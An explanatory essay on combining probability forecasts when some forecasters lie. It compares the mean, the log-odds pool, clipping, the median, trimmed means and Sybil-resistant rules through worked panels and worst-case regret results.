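# Combining forecasts when some forecasters may be lying

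## What can an adversarial forecaster do, and what should a combined forecast withstand?

Forecast aggregation means combining several forecasts of the same event into one. Meteorologists combine the outputs of different weather models, forecasting websites combine the guesses of thousands of volunteers, and governments combine the estimates of a panel of advisers when they need a single probability to act on. The procedure for combining forecasts is called an aggregation rule, and the simplest and most common is the mean. Most work on aggregation rules assumes that every contributor is trying to be right. That assumption fails when a contributor wants the combined forecast to be wrong, or wants it to be high or low regardless of the truth. It is an open question which rules still give a usable probability in that case.

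### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast gives an event a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow. A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong, since it will sometimes rain on days when a good forecaster said 0.3, so forecasters are scored over many questions. The best-known score comes from Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he worried about colleagues "playing the system" by choosing forecasts for their effect on their scores instead of reporting what they thought of the weather. His remedy was squared error. In today's yes/no version, a forecast of p has a Brier score of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who says 0.5 every time gets exactly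 0.25.

Brier added the errors on "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large as they would be if he had counted only one. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on his scale, and a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42.

Why square the error? Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, shows what goes wrong with a more obvious scheme, which pays a forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she believes in a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, an honest report earns her 0.54 on average, and a false claim of 100% sun earns her 0.70. The Brier score removes this temptation. For a forecaster who believes q and reports p, the expected score is

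q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Her report does not affect the first term. The second term is zero only if she reports what she believes, and otherwise it is the amount by which lying worsens her expected score. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if, as here, the honest forecast is the unique best one in expectation (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

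The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a perfect score is 0 and there is no lower limit. It heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that uses the log score, calculates that moving from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster 0.009 if she is right and loses her 2.3 if she is wrong. Metaculus only accepts forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%, a limit that also matters when forecasters lie.

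### Why averaging helps

Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, but their mean forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, their scores average 0.50 and the mean forecast scores 0.49. The mean forecast does better by 0.01 either way because, under squared error, the forecasters' average score always equals the score of their mean forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. In *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, Steinhardt and Jagadeesan use Jensen's inequality to show more generally that the mean forecast scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average, including under the log score. In their forecasting class, the mean of the students' forecasts beat 68% of the students on one question and 92% over five.

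The guarantee has two limits. First, it compares the mean with the average member, not with the truth, and honest forecasters' errors cancel only if they point in different directions (Metaculus adds that the whole group must not share a bias). Second, it still holds when a liar joins, which makes it nearly useless as a protection against lying. Suppose two honest forecasters say 0.8, a liar says 0, and the event happens. The mean is 0.53 and scores 0.22, which beats the average member's 0.36 only because the lie worsened that average. Either honest forecaster alone would have scored 0.04.

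### Odds and log-odds

If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a probability of 0.5, 1.10 at 0.75, 4.60 at 0.99 and 6.91 at 0.999. At 0.25, 0.01 and 0.001 they are −1.10, −4.60 and −6.91. Their magnitude grows without limit as the probability nears 0 or 1.

As Neyman explains, log-odds measure the strength of evidence. When someone updates on new evidence by Bayes' rule, the log-odds change by an amount that depends only on how many times more likely the evidence is if the event is true than if it is false. Say one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test comes up positive ten times as often for the sick as for the healthy. A positive result moves the log-odds from −6.91 to −4.60, or from 0.1% to about 1%. Equal steps in probability can therefore require very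 different amounts of evidence. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 takes hardly any (0.04 in log-odds), but going from 0.989 to 0.999 takes evidence about eleven times as likely if the event is true as if it is false.

Logarithmic pooling averages forecasters' log-odds instead of their probabilities. In Neyman's example, a monster is under one of three beds. One expert looks under Bed 1, sees nothing, and gives it 0.04%, splitting the rest evenly between the other two. A second expert does the same with Bed 2. The plain mean puts only 50% on Bed 3, while the logarithmic pool puts 95% there, which is much more sensible. But suppose the first expert is lying and the monster is under Bed 1. The plain mean still gives that bed 25%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 2.7%. Giving great weight to near-certain forecasts works well when the experts have actually looked, but the rule uses only the reported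 probabilities, so it gives a lie the same weight as an honest report.

### Mistaken forecasters and adversarial ones

An honest forecaster reports what she believes, even if she is wrong. An adversarial forecaster, or liar, reports a number meant to make the combined forecast wrong or push it in a chosen direction. One report isn't enough to distinguish them, because an honest forecaster may also give a probability of 0.01 to something that then happens. But a liar chooses the direction of the error and can adjust its size to the other forecasts.

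Forecasters who lie can therefore do more damage than forecasters who answer at random. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2025) trained 100 image classifiers, pooled their yes/no answers, and then added corrupted classifiers. The pooling rules they tried generally did better when the added classifiers answered at random than when they always contradicted the honest majority. Each classifier that contradicts the majority reduces its margin, while random answers leave the margin unchanged on average.

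A rule for combining forecasts can be optimal in the sense some papers call "robust" and still offer no protection against a liar. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, look for rules whose worst-case performance is good across the ways the experts' private information could be related, but they assume the experts are non-strategic. Guo, Hartline, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, use "robust" in the same sense.

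Proper scores don't solve the problem either, because they give a forecaster a reason to be honest only if she cares about her score. By the formula above, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.75 and reports 0.01 worsens her expected Brier score by 0.74², or about 0.55. She will lie if a bribe, or her stake in the decision, is worth more to her than that.

Dishonesty does not always hurt the panel, though. Suppose the two forecasters at 0.6 and 0.8 secretly agree to both say 0.7. Their total Brier penalty drops by 0.02 whether or not the event occurs. This illustrates a general result, which Neyman credits to Chun and Shachter, that paying each expert by a proper score invites collusion. The two are gaming their pay, but the mean is still 0.7, so they are not adversarial in the sense that matters here.

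### Ways of attacking

The simplest attack, and the easiest to notice, is for one forecaster to lie by reporting a probability of 0 or 1, or as close as the platform permits. The attacker needs no accomplices and only has to know which way to push the combined forecast.

Several liars can do more by coordinating, particularly if they see the other reports first. Guo and Kong open with the example of five judges scoring an athlete, some of whom have taken bribes. In their formal model, the liars know the true answer, read every honest report before choosing their own, and collude. This is pessimistic because real liars seldom know the outcome in advance, but they can easily read the other reports wherever a site displays a running aggregate. Metaculus hides its aggregate for an initial period on many tournament questions to stop people copying it, which also gives liars less information when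 they choose their reports.

A forecaster can also lie modestly, staying inside the range of the honest forecasts. If honest opinion runs from 0.60 to 0.90, a liar who wants a low number can say 0.60, and no check for outliers will single that report out. Each such lie moves the result less than an extreme one would, but it barely worsens the liar's expected score. For someone who believes 0.75, reporting 0.60 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0225, about a twenty-fourth of the penalty for reporting 0.01.

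An adversarial forecaster can forecast honestly for as long as it takes to earn trust, then lie on the one question that matters. It incurs no penalty until it lies.

One person can also pose as many forecasters by opening several accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. This undermines any guarantee of the form "safe as long as fewer than a third of the forecasters are lying", because the fraction is of accounts, not people. For example, if eight honest forecasters have one account each, one liar with eight accounts controls half the panel.

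In the last attack, the adversary falsifies what the panel's members read, so that honest forecasters all make the same mistake.

### The breakdown point and the worst shift

The breakdown point is a standard measure of how much bad data a statistical method can withstand. For an aggregation rule, it is the smallest share of adversarial forecasters that can move the combined forecast to any value they like. *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2023) traces the idea to work by Hodges in 1967 and Hampel in 1971. For quantities without limits, such as a company's profit next year, the mean of n forecasts has a breakdown point of 1/n, because a single extreme forecast can move it to any value. The median, or middle forecast, has a breakdown point of about one half. Both results are given in *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional*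 (2018).

This ranking reverses for probabilities, because a liar can't report anything below 0 or above 1. If ten people forecast and one of them lies, the mean moves by at most 0.1. The mean reaches 0 only if every forecaster reports 0, so its breakdown point, read literally, is 100%. The median reaches 0 as soon as a majority reports 0. By that measure, the mean is far safer than the median. This is absurd advice for anyone worried about two liars in ten, because a forecast can be ruined long before it reaches 0 or 1.

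The size of the worst shift also matters. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) defines two ways to measure this. One is the smallest share of the data that somebody must change to move a result by a stated amount, and the other is the largest shift that changing m of n observations can force. For a mean of probabilities, the worst downward shift comes from setting the m highest reports to 0, which lowers the mean by their sum divided by n. This is never more than m/n, so moving the mean by 0.2 takes at least a fifth of the panel.

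An average of log-odds has no such ceiling, so a liar can pull it down as far as they want by reporting a probability close enough to 0. Limiting the range of permitted forecasts restores a ceiling. If every forecast must be between 0.1% and 99.9%, changing one of ten reports shifts the average log-odds by at most 1.38, which multiplies or divides the combined odds by at most about four.

How big a shift is tolerable depends on the decision. Neyman imagines a governor of Florida who must decide whether to evacuate Miami before a hurricane. Three weather models give the chance of a direct hit as 10%, 25% and 70%, so the mean is 35%. If the governor evacuates at 30% or above, someone could prevent the evacuation by tampering with the middle model so that it gives 1%, which lowers the mean by eight percentage points to 27%.

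Resistance to shifts cannot be the only goal, because a rule that forecasts 0.5 for every question is immune to liars but useless. Guo and Kong therefore judge a rule by its regret, meaning how much worse it does than a benchmark. Their benchmark is an imaginary aggregator who knows which reports are honest and how the honest forecasters' information is related. Worst-case error without a benchmark would not distinguish between rules, because every rule performs badly if the honest forecasters know nothing.

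### A panel of ten

To compare the rules, we can use an example in which eight honest forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. Two liars who want a low combined forecast both say 0.01. The event happens, but beforehand no one can tell from the reports alone that the two at 0.01 are lying. They could equally be the only forecasters who have seen some decisive evidence.

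| Forecast | Who | Log-odds | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | honest | 0.41 | 0.160 | −0.51 |
| 0.65 | honest | 0.62 | 0.123 | −0.43 |
| 0.70 | honest | 0.85 | 0.090 | −0.36 |
| 0.75 | honest (two members) | 1.10 | 0.063 | −0.29 |
| 0.80 | honest | 1.39 | 0.040 | −0.22 |
| 0.85 | honest | 1.73 | 0.023 | −0.16 |
| 0.90 | honest | 2.20 | 0.010 | −0.11 |
| 0.01 | liars (two members) | −4.60 | 0.980 | −4.61 |

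## How far can a few liars move a mean, a median or a trimmed mean?

The eight honest forecasts have a mean and a median of 0.75, and averaging their log-odds gives 0.764. Once the two liars' forecasts are added, the combined forecast depends heavily on the rule used to combine them. The table shows the results when the liars say 0.01, 0.001, or 0.60 (the lowest honest forecast).

| Rule | Honest eight only | Liars at 0.01 | Liars at 0.001 | Liars at 0.60 |
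|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.750 | 0.602 | 0.600 | 0.720 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.764 | 0.505 | 0.391 | 0.735 |
| Average of log-odds, after clipping to 0.05–0.95 | 0.764 | 0.587 | 0.587 | 0.735 |
| Median | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 0.750 | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Mean without the two reports furthest from it | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.681 |

### The mean

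If k of n reports are lies, the mean equals

(1 − k/n) × (honest mean) + (k/n) × (liars' mean).

If k of n forecasters lie, they move the mean by k/n times the distance between their own mean and the honest one. That distance can't exceed 1, so they can't move the mean by more than k/n. If two of ten forecasters lie by saying 0.01 and the honest mean is 0.75, the overall mean falls by 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.148, to 0.602. If the liars had said 0 instead, it would have fallen by only another 0.002.

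The statistician Francis Galton disliked the mean because it gives extreme estimates more influence. The chapter *Statistical Investigations* in the biography *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* quotes his complaint that the average gives "a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". According to the biography, his 1907 letter to *Nature*, "One Vote, One Value", dealt with juries that set damages and committees that set grants. His complaint applies more strongly to damages, which have no upper limit, than to probabilities.

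A small shift can still matter a lot if the event is rare. Suppose 99 honest forecasters put the chance of a dam failure at 0.001 and one liar says 0.999. The mean rises by about one percentage point to 0.011, which is eleven times the honest figure.

### The average of log-odds

A logarithmic pool averages the forecasters' log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes an equivalent method that takes the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities and of the "no" probabilities, then rescales the two results so that they add up to 1.

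The liars' share of the average is again k/n, but log-odds have no floor. In the panel, the honest log-odds average 1.173 and the liars' are −4.595, so the combined figure is

0.8 × 1.173 + 0.2 × (−4.595) ≈ 0.02,

or a probability of 0.505. If the event happens, that scores 0.245, hardly better than saying 0.5 to everything. Each time both liars divide their odds by ten, the combined odds shrink by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. At 0.001 the liars get the forecast down to 0.391, and at one in a million they get it to 0.139.

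One liar is enough to move the combined forecast to any value. The odds of the eight honest forecasters, multiplied together, come to about 12,000 to 1 in favor of the event. A ninth forecaster who gives odds of 1 to 12,000 brings the combined forecast to exactly 0.5. To bring it to 0.1, she would have to report a probability of about one in five trillion, which is absurd, but a web form that accepts any number between 0 and 1 would allow it. A report of exactly 0 makes the combined forecast 0 whatever the others say, unless somebody else reports exactly 1, in which case the formula is undefined. The breakdown point is therefore 1/n, as it is for a mean of company profits or jury damages.

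The log-odds average is sometimes the harder one to move. In the dam example, the liar's forecast of 0.999 raises it only from 0.001 to 0.00115, because 99 forecasters who are nearly certain outweigh one who is equally certain of the opposite. It is easiest to move when honest forecasters are moderately unsure and a liar claims to be nearly certain, as in the panel of ten.

### Clipping

Clipping sets a floor and a ceiling in advance and moves any report outside them to the nearest limit. With limits of 0.05 and 0.95, both liars count as 0.05 and the log-odds average is 0.587, however far below 0.05 they report.

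If reports must lie between c and 1 − c, their log-odds lie between −L and L, where L = ln((1 − c)/c). Changing k of n reports can shift the average log-odds by at most 2kL/n. With c = 0.05, L is 2.94, so changing two reports in ten can multiply or divide the combined odds by at most 3.2. With Metaculus's wider limits, the maximum factor is almost 16.

Narrower limits give more protection, and with limits of 0.10 and 0.90 the panel's forecast is 0.622. But clipping also makes honest forecasts less extreme. If all ten people on a panel have good reason to say 0.99, limits of 0.05 and 0.95 reduce their combined forecast to 0.95. Moderate clipping doesn't make the log-odds average especially safe here, since 0.587 is still lower than the 0.602 from a plain mean. Clipping the reports before taking a plain mean has very little effect (0.610), because those reports already lie between 0 and 1.

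### The median

With an even number of reports, the median is the average of the middle two. In the panel of ten, these are 0.70 and 0.75, which gives 0.725. The liars get the same median by reporting 0.60 as by reporting 0.001, because both values are below the middle two.

If less than half of the panel is lying, the median stays within the range of the honest forecasts. If it fell below every honest forecast, all the reports at or below it would be lies, and those make up at least half of the panel. The same argument rules out a median above every honest forecast. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT course notes, uses this fact in its proofs about more elaborate estimators.

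The median can still move a long way within that range, though. Each liar at the bottom moves it half a place down the ranking of honest forecasts. The next table keeps the eight honest forecasters and adds liars who forecast 0.01, one at a time.

| Liars | Mean | Average of log-odds | Median | Trimmed mean, two from each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.668 | 0.630 | 0.750 | 0.730 |
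| 2 | 0.602 | 0.505 | 0.725 | 0.708 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.401 | 0.700 | 0.609 |
| 4 | 0.503 | 0.321 | 0.675 | 0.534 |
| 5 | 0.465 | 0.260 | 0.650 | 0.476 |
| 6 | 0.433 | 0.214 | 0.625 | 0.429 |
| 7 | 0.405 | 0.180 | 0.600 | 0.391 |
| 8 | 0.380 | 0.153 | 0.305 | 0.359 |
| 9 | 0.358 | 0.132 | 0.010 | 0.332 |

With seven liars, the median falls to the lowest honest forecast, 0.60. With eight, it is the average of 0.60 and the liars' 0.01. With nine, the liars are a majority and can set the median to any value they choose. Galton (1907) argued for the median on the grounds that a majority of voters would reject any other number as too high or too low. That reliance on the majority is also why the median fails when most forecasters are lying.

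The effect of shifting the median by half a place depends on how much the honest forecasters disagree. The panel's honest forecasts are evenly spread, so the steps are small. But suppose four honest forecasters say 0.20 and four say 0.90. Their mean and median are both 0.55. One liar at 0.01 lowers the mean to 0.49 and the median to 0.20. The median thus has no guarantee like the mean's k/n. In the worst case, a liar who tips the balance between two honest camps moves it almost from one end of the scale to the other. The median is therefore an excellent choice when the honest members of a panel roughly agree, but it is risky when they form two opposing camps.

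### The trimmed mean

A trimmed mean discards the k lowest and the k highest reports and averages the rest. With k = 2, this removes both reports of 0.01, but also the honest 0.85 and 0.90. The remaining six average 0.708. The forecast still drops because the two lies are discarded instead of 0.60 and 0.65, which stay in the average.

Suppose we drop the k highest and k lowest reports, and no more than k people lie. Each remaining report has at least k others at or below it and k at or above it, so it can't fall outside the range of the honest forecasts. The liars can lower the mean most by submitting the k lowest reports, because the trimming then removes their reports and the k highest honest forecasts. Trimming also fixes the main weakness of the log-odds average. If we discard the same four reports and average the log-odds of the other six, we get 0.713.

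The trimmed mean's protection weakens quickly once more than k people lie. A third liar at 0.01 lowers it from 0.708 to 0.609, because one lie now survives trimming and counts for one seventh of the result, compared with one eleventh in a plain mean of all eleven reports. In general, m liars on the same side leave m − k lies among the n − 2k surviving reports. For quantities without limits, the breakdown point is (k + 1)/n. With six liars, the trimmed mean is 0.429, slightly lower than the plain mean of 0.433. Trimming removes two of the six liars, but it also removes two of the eight honest forecasters, the two whose reports were furthest from the lies.

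Two liars lower the trimmed mean to 0.708 whether they say 0.60 or 0.01, so they lose no influence by lying modestly. With a plain mean, they would lose most of their influence, because saying 0.60 lowers the mean only to 0.720, while saying 0.01 lowers it to 0.602.

Steinhardt and Jagadeesan also give their students code for a version that discards the reports furthest from the mean, on whichever side they fall. If the liars say 0.01, this version removes both lies, keeps all the honest forecasts, and returns 0.75. But if the liars say 0.60, the mean is 0.72 and the two reports furthest from it are 0.85 and 0.90. The rule then discards two honest forecasts, keeps both lies, and returns 0.681. Removing outliers defends well against crude lies but can make subtle ones more effective, so an attacker who knows the rule should lie modestly.

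### Exaggeration

Under a mean, even a forecaster with good motives can have a reason to misreport. Suppose the honest member at 0.60 wants the combined forecast to be as accurate as possible. By the Brier formula, she expects it to score best at 0.60 and worse the further it is from that. The other seven honest forecasts add up to 5.40, so the mean of the eight is 0.75 if she reports 0.60 and 0.675 if she reports 0. She therefore reports 0, even though she doesn't believe it. The member at 0.90 has the same reason to report 1.

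With a median, she has no reason to do this. The median is 0.75 when she reports 0.60, and it stays at 0.75 if she reports 0.30 or 0. She can move it only by reporting something above 0.75, which would raise it when she wants it lower.

The argument works for anyone with single-peaked preferences, meaning that they like one result best and like others less the further those are from it in either direction. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody with such preferences can gain by reporting something other than their favorite result. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the strategy-proof rules that treat voters alike and are efficient, which on a line means never going outside the range of the reports. Each rule takes the median of the voters' reports and a smaller number of fixed extra ballots. These rules include the plain median but not the plain mean.

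When the number of reports is even, averaging the two middle ones brings back a little of the mean's vulnerability to misreporting. In the panel of ten, that average is 0.725. The honest forecaster at 0.70 would prefer a result of 0.70, and she can get it by reporting 0.65. To restore strategy-proofness, the organizer has to pick one of the two middle reports instead of averaging them. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, take the lower one, which would make the panel's forecast 0.70.

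Moulin's result offers only limited protection against liars, because "truthful" here means reporting the result you want, which need not be what you believe. Someone who believes 0.80 but wants the combined forecast to be as low as possible can report 0 and still count as truthful. With the median, they gain nothing by reporting 0 instead of 0.60, but they can still gain by reporting 0.60 instead of 0.80.

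Strategy-proof rules can also be very fragile. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) points out that choosing the lowest report is strategy-proof, as is choosing the second lowest or any other fixed position in the order. But a single liar can push the lowest report down as far as they like. The MIT notes prove that the j-th lowest of n reports can withstand as many arbitrary reports as the smaller of j − 1 and n − j, so the middle position withstands the most.

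The extra ballots in Moulin's theorem allow compromises between a median and a mean. *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) applies his approach to experts' probabilities. It is meant for cases where nobody can pay experts for accuracy, because the event is far in the future or a bad decision would be catastrophic. For a single yes/no event and n experts, one of the paper's rules amounts to adding n + 1 extra ballots at 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1 and taking the median. The result is the highest probability y such that at least a share y of the panel reports y or more. If every expert reports 0 or 1, this is the mean.

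This rule gives 0.70 for the eight honest forecasters, since six of them (75%) say at least 0.70 but only five (62.5%) say at least 0.75. Adding the two liars lowers the result to 0.65. Forecasters never gain by exaggerating, and changing k of the n reports can't shift the result by more than k/n, so two opposing camps are less of a danger to this rule than to a median. Its drawback is a pull toward the middle, which lowers the honest panel's 0.75 to 0.70 even without the liars.

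### Fake identities

All these guarantees can fail under a Sybil attack, in which one person reports from several accounts. Todo and colleagues give an example in which three people want results of 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so the median is 2. If the person who wants 1 opens two more accounts and reports 1 from each, the reports are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the median is 1. Moulin's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each person sends only one report.

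In the panel, someone with nine email addresses can produce the last row of the table above and set the median to 0.01. Three addresses are enough to get an extreme fake report into a trimmed mean that discards two reports from each end. No formula can fix this as long as every account has the same weight. Suppose eight accounts report 0.75 and eight report 0.01. Either group could be fake, and a rule that uses only the reports has to return the same number in both cases.

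Some rules make extra accounts worthless, but they are poor forecasting rules. Todo and colleagues proved that if a rule is efficient, treats accounts alike, and never rewards anyone for using several, then the organizer must fix a default value in advance. If there are reports on both sides of the default, the result is the default, and otherwise it is the report closest to the default. With a default of 0.50, the eight honest forecasters get 0.60. One liar at 0.01 changes that to 0.50, and a thousand more fake accounts change nothing. But a thousand more honest forecasters at 0.90 can't move the result back above 0.50 either. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (Todo, Okada and Yokoo, 2019), a later paper on choosing a location in a network, describes this property as ignoring duplicate ballots. A forecasting panel can hardly ignore duplicates, because averaging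 out honest errors depends on counting how many people give each answer.

A less drastic defense assumes an upper limit on the share of fake voters. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, study votes between a proposal and the status quo. Their rule adds extra votes for the status quo. If 30 of 100 voters are fake and all 30 support the proposal, 30 added votes cancel them, so the proposal passes only if more honest voters support it than oppose it. If the fakes all oppose it instead, the 70 honest voters can still outvote the 30 fakes and the 30 added votes. With 34 fakes, the rule would need 34 added votes, and a proposal that all 66 honest voters support could lose by 68 votes to 66. The limit is one third if everybody votes, and it falls when some honest voters don't vote. If a fifth of all voters are fake, the rule can tolerate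 just under a fifth being absent.

Meir and colleagues extend the rule to choosing a point on a scale, so it can be tried on forecasts. Suppose the status quo is 0.5 and two reports at that value are added to the panel of ten. If the two liars report 0.99 to raise the forecast, the median is 0.75, the same as the honest median. Without the added reports, it would be 0.775. But if the liars report 0.01, the added reports also pull the median down, to 0.675 instead of 0.725. The rule only stops fakes from pushing the result further from the status quo than honest opinion would take it. That is useful if a false alarm is the main danger and the status quo is a low probability, but the same status quo helps liars who want a real danger to look unlikely.

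## Is there a provably best rule when the number of liars is known?

Every rule in the last section does badly in some circumstances. To find the best rule, researchers treat the choice as a game. The organizer of the panel announces an aggregation rule. An opponent, which game theorists call "nature", then chooses what each honest forecaster knows and how their information overlaps, so as to make the rule do as badly as possible. Any liars choose their reports with the same aim. The best rule is the one with the smallest worst-case regret.

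### The game without liars

*Robust Forecast Aggregation* assumes that every forecaster is honest and applies Bayes' rule correctly. The organizer sees only the forecasts. The benchmark is an omniscient expert, who sees all the forecasters' evidence and knows how it bears on the event. Under squared error, the regret equals the average squared distance between the combined forecast and the omniscient expert's. A rule that always returns 0.5 has a regret of at most 0.25, because no probability is more than 0.5 away from 0.5.

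No rule can beat 0.25 if there are no limits on how the forecasters' information relates to the event. Suppose two forecasters each see a different coin toss, and the event happens if the coins differ. One coin alone is uninformative, so both forecasters say 0.5, but someone who saw both coins would be certain. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) show in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* that the figure stays at 0.25 even if the organizer knows how often each forecaster gives each forecast.

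Rules can do much better when fewer situations are possible. Suppose one forecaster knows everything the other knows, and perhaps more, but the organizer doesn't know which one it is. The plain mean then has a regret of 0.0625. Its worst case is when one forecaster knows nothing and says 0.5 while the other knows the answer and says 0 or 1, so the mean is off by 0.25. The best rule has a regret of 0.0225, equivalent to being off by 0.15. It weights each forecast p by 1/(p(1 − p)), or by the square root of that if the forecasts are more than 0.4 apart. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 it returns 0.82, while the mean is 0.75. Chen and colleagues found that when two forecasters instead have independent evidence, a formula based on log-odds has a regret within 0.0001 of 0.0225. Both rules give more weight to confident forecasts, so a liar can gain influence by reporting a forecast near 0 or 1.

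Adding more honest forecasters makes the worst case worse. For n equally accurate forecasters with independent evidence, *Robust Forecast Aggregation* proves that every rule has a regret of at least

0.25 − 3√(ln n / n),

which approaches 0.25 as n grows. The difficulty is that the organizer doesn't know the base rate, meaning the probability of the event before anyone has seen evidence. Imagine a huge crowd in which three quarters say 0.75 and one quarter say 0.25. If the base rate is 50%, the event is almost certain to happen. If the base rate is 70%, it is almost certain not to, because otherwise about 96% of the crowd would be saying 0.75.

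The formula gives a positive number only for crowds of about a thousand or more, so it has no bearing on a panel of ten. The benchmark is also very demanding, because the omniscient expert gains from every new forecaster. If the benchmark were the best single forecaster, the organizer could get zero regret by copying any one of them, because they are all equally accurate.

### Adding liars

Guo and Kong add k liars to a panel of n but simplify the forecasters' reports to "yes" or "no." Each honest forecaster reports the signal she sees, which is yes with probability a if the event will happen and b if it won't. Both probabilities and the base rate μ are the same for every honest forecaster. Nature chooses how their signals are correlated. The liars are all-knowing and collude. The organizer sees only the number of yeses, x, and turns it into a probability. The omniscient expert sees only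 the honest answers and knows how they are correlated.

Guo and Kong first measure error by the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. Earlier work had found that the plain mean is optimal under this measure if nobody lies. With k liars, they prove that the k-trimmed mean is optimal, provided that the liars' share is not too large. For yes/no answers, it returns 0 if at most k people say yes, 1 if at least n − k do, and (x − k)/(n − 2k) in between. If γ is the liars' share, k/n, the regret is

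r = e(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ),

where e = μ(1 − a) + (1 − μ)b is the chance that a single honest forecaster is wrong.

This is a valid reason to trim, but absolute error is a poor way to score probabilities because it rewards false certainty, just as the payment scheme Neyman criticizes does. Guo and Kong themselves consider absolute error better suited to yes/no decisions.

Under squared error, the best rule has the same shape but is less extreme. Its forecast is flat up to k yeses, rises in a straight line to n − k, and is flat after that. The two flat levels are probabilities between 0 and 1 that depend on the base rate, the honest forecasters' accuracy and the liars' share.

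### Ten forecasters, two liars

Take a panel of ten with two liars, a base rate of 50%, and honest forecasters who are right 80% of the time (so a = 0.8 and b = 0.2). Nature's best choice is to make the honest forecasters err in blocs:

| | Honest yeses | Liars' yeses | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 8 | 0 | 8 | 73.3% |
| Event happens | 2 | 0 | 2 | 26.7% |
| Event doesn't happen | 6 | 2 | 8 | 26.7% |
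| Event doesn't happen | 0 | 2 | 2 | 73.3% |

On average, the honest eight are still right 80% of the time. The omniscient expert makes no mistakes, because eight or two honest yeses mean that the event will happen, and six or none mean that it won't. But the organizer sees a total of either eight or two in both cases. The best response to a total of eight is 0.733, and the best response to two is 0.267. The two optimal rules are:

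| Yeses out of ten | 0–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under absolute error (trimmed mean) | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Best under squared error | 0.267 | 0.344 | 0.422 | 0.5 | 0.578 | 0.656 | 0.733 |

The trimmed mean has a regret of 0.267 under absolute error, and the other rule has a regret of 0.196 under squared error. Under squared error, the trimmed mean's worst-case regret is still 0.267, because it is completely wrong 26.7% of the time. That is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5. A trimmed mean of yes/no answers is therefore a bad source of probabilities if the honest forecasters might make the same mistakes.

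In general, the squared-error regret is the average of p(1 − p), where p is whichever of the two flat levels the organizer ends up reporting in nature's worst case. When the base rate is 50% and honest forecasters are equally accurate on both kinds of event, the levels are r and 1 − r, so the regret is r(1 − r). For honest forecasters who are right 80% of the time:

| Liars' share | Regret, absolute error | Regret, squared error | Range of the squared-error rule |
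|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.174 | 0.225 to 0.775 |
| 20% | 0.267 | 0.196 | 0.267 to 0.733 |
| 30% | 0.350 | 0.228 | 0.350 to 0.650 |
| 37.5% | 0.500 | 0.250 | always 0.5 |

With 37.5% liars, the panel is worthless in the worst case, even though liars are a minority. If the honest forecasters are right only 60% of the time, this happens with one liar in six.

### Why the proof works, and why panel size doesn't matter

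The first half of the proof uses the table of blocs to show that no rule can have a lower regret than the one stated, since every rule must give the same forecast for a total of eight whether or not the event will happen. The second half shows that nature and the liars can't push the optimal rule's regret any higher. Extra yeses never lower the rule's forecast, so the liars do best by saying no when the event will happen and yes when it won't. Between k and n − k the rule is a straight line and both error measures are convex, so nature raises regret most by moving the totals to the two ends of that range.

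The mathematics is easier when at least one forecaster lies. Guo and Kong found no simple formula for the best squared-error rule when everyone is honest. In that case, an arrangement that increases the organizer's error may also increase the omniscient expert's, so it is hard to tell which arrangement produces the most regret. With at least one liar, an arrangement can maximize the organizer's error while the omniscient expert makes none.

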